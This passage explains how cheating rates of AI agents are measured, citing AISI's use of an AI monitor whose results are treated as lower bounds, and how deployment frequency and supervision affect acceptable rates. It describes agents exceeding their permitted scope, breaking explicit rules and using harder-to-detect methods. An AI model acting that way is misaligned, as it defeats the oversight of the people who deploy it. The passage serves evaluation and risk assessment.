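Each rate still depends on yes-or-no labels, because every run has to be classed as cheating or not. In its own tests, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts a run as cheating if the model goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. An AI monitor labels each run from its record. AISI treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. If a monitor caught only 80% of cheating, a measured rate of 8% would mean a true rate of 10%.

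A cheating rate also counts a trivial shortcut the same as a serious breach. The Decoder reports AISI's warning that even if the rate stays constant, the consequences could grow as models become more capable, because stronger models may find more harmful methods that are harder to detect.

How much cheating is acceptable depends on how often an agent runs and how closely people supervise it, as well as on the rate at which it cheats. If an agent cheats in 1% of runs, independently, a company that runs it 100 times a day has a 63% chance of at least one incident on any given day. A company that has a person check every result might accept a rate of 8%, while one that lets an agent move money unsupervised might reject 1%.
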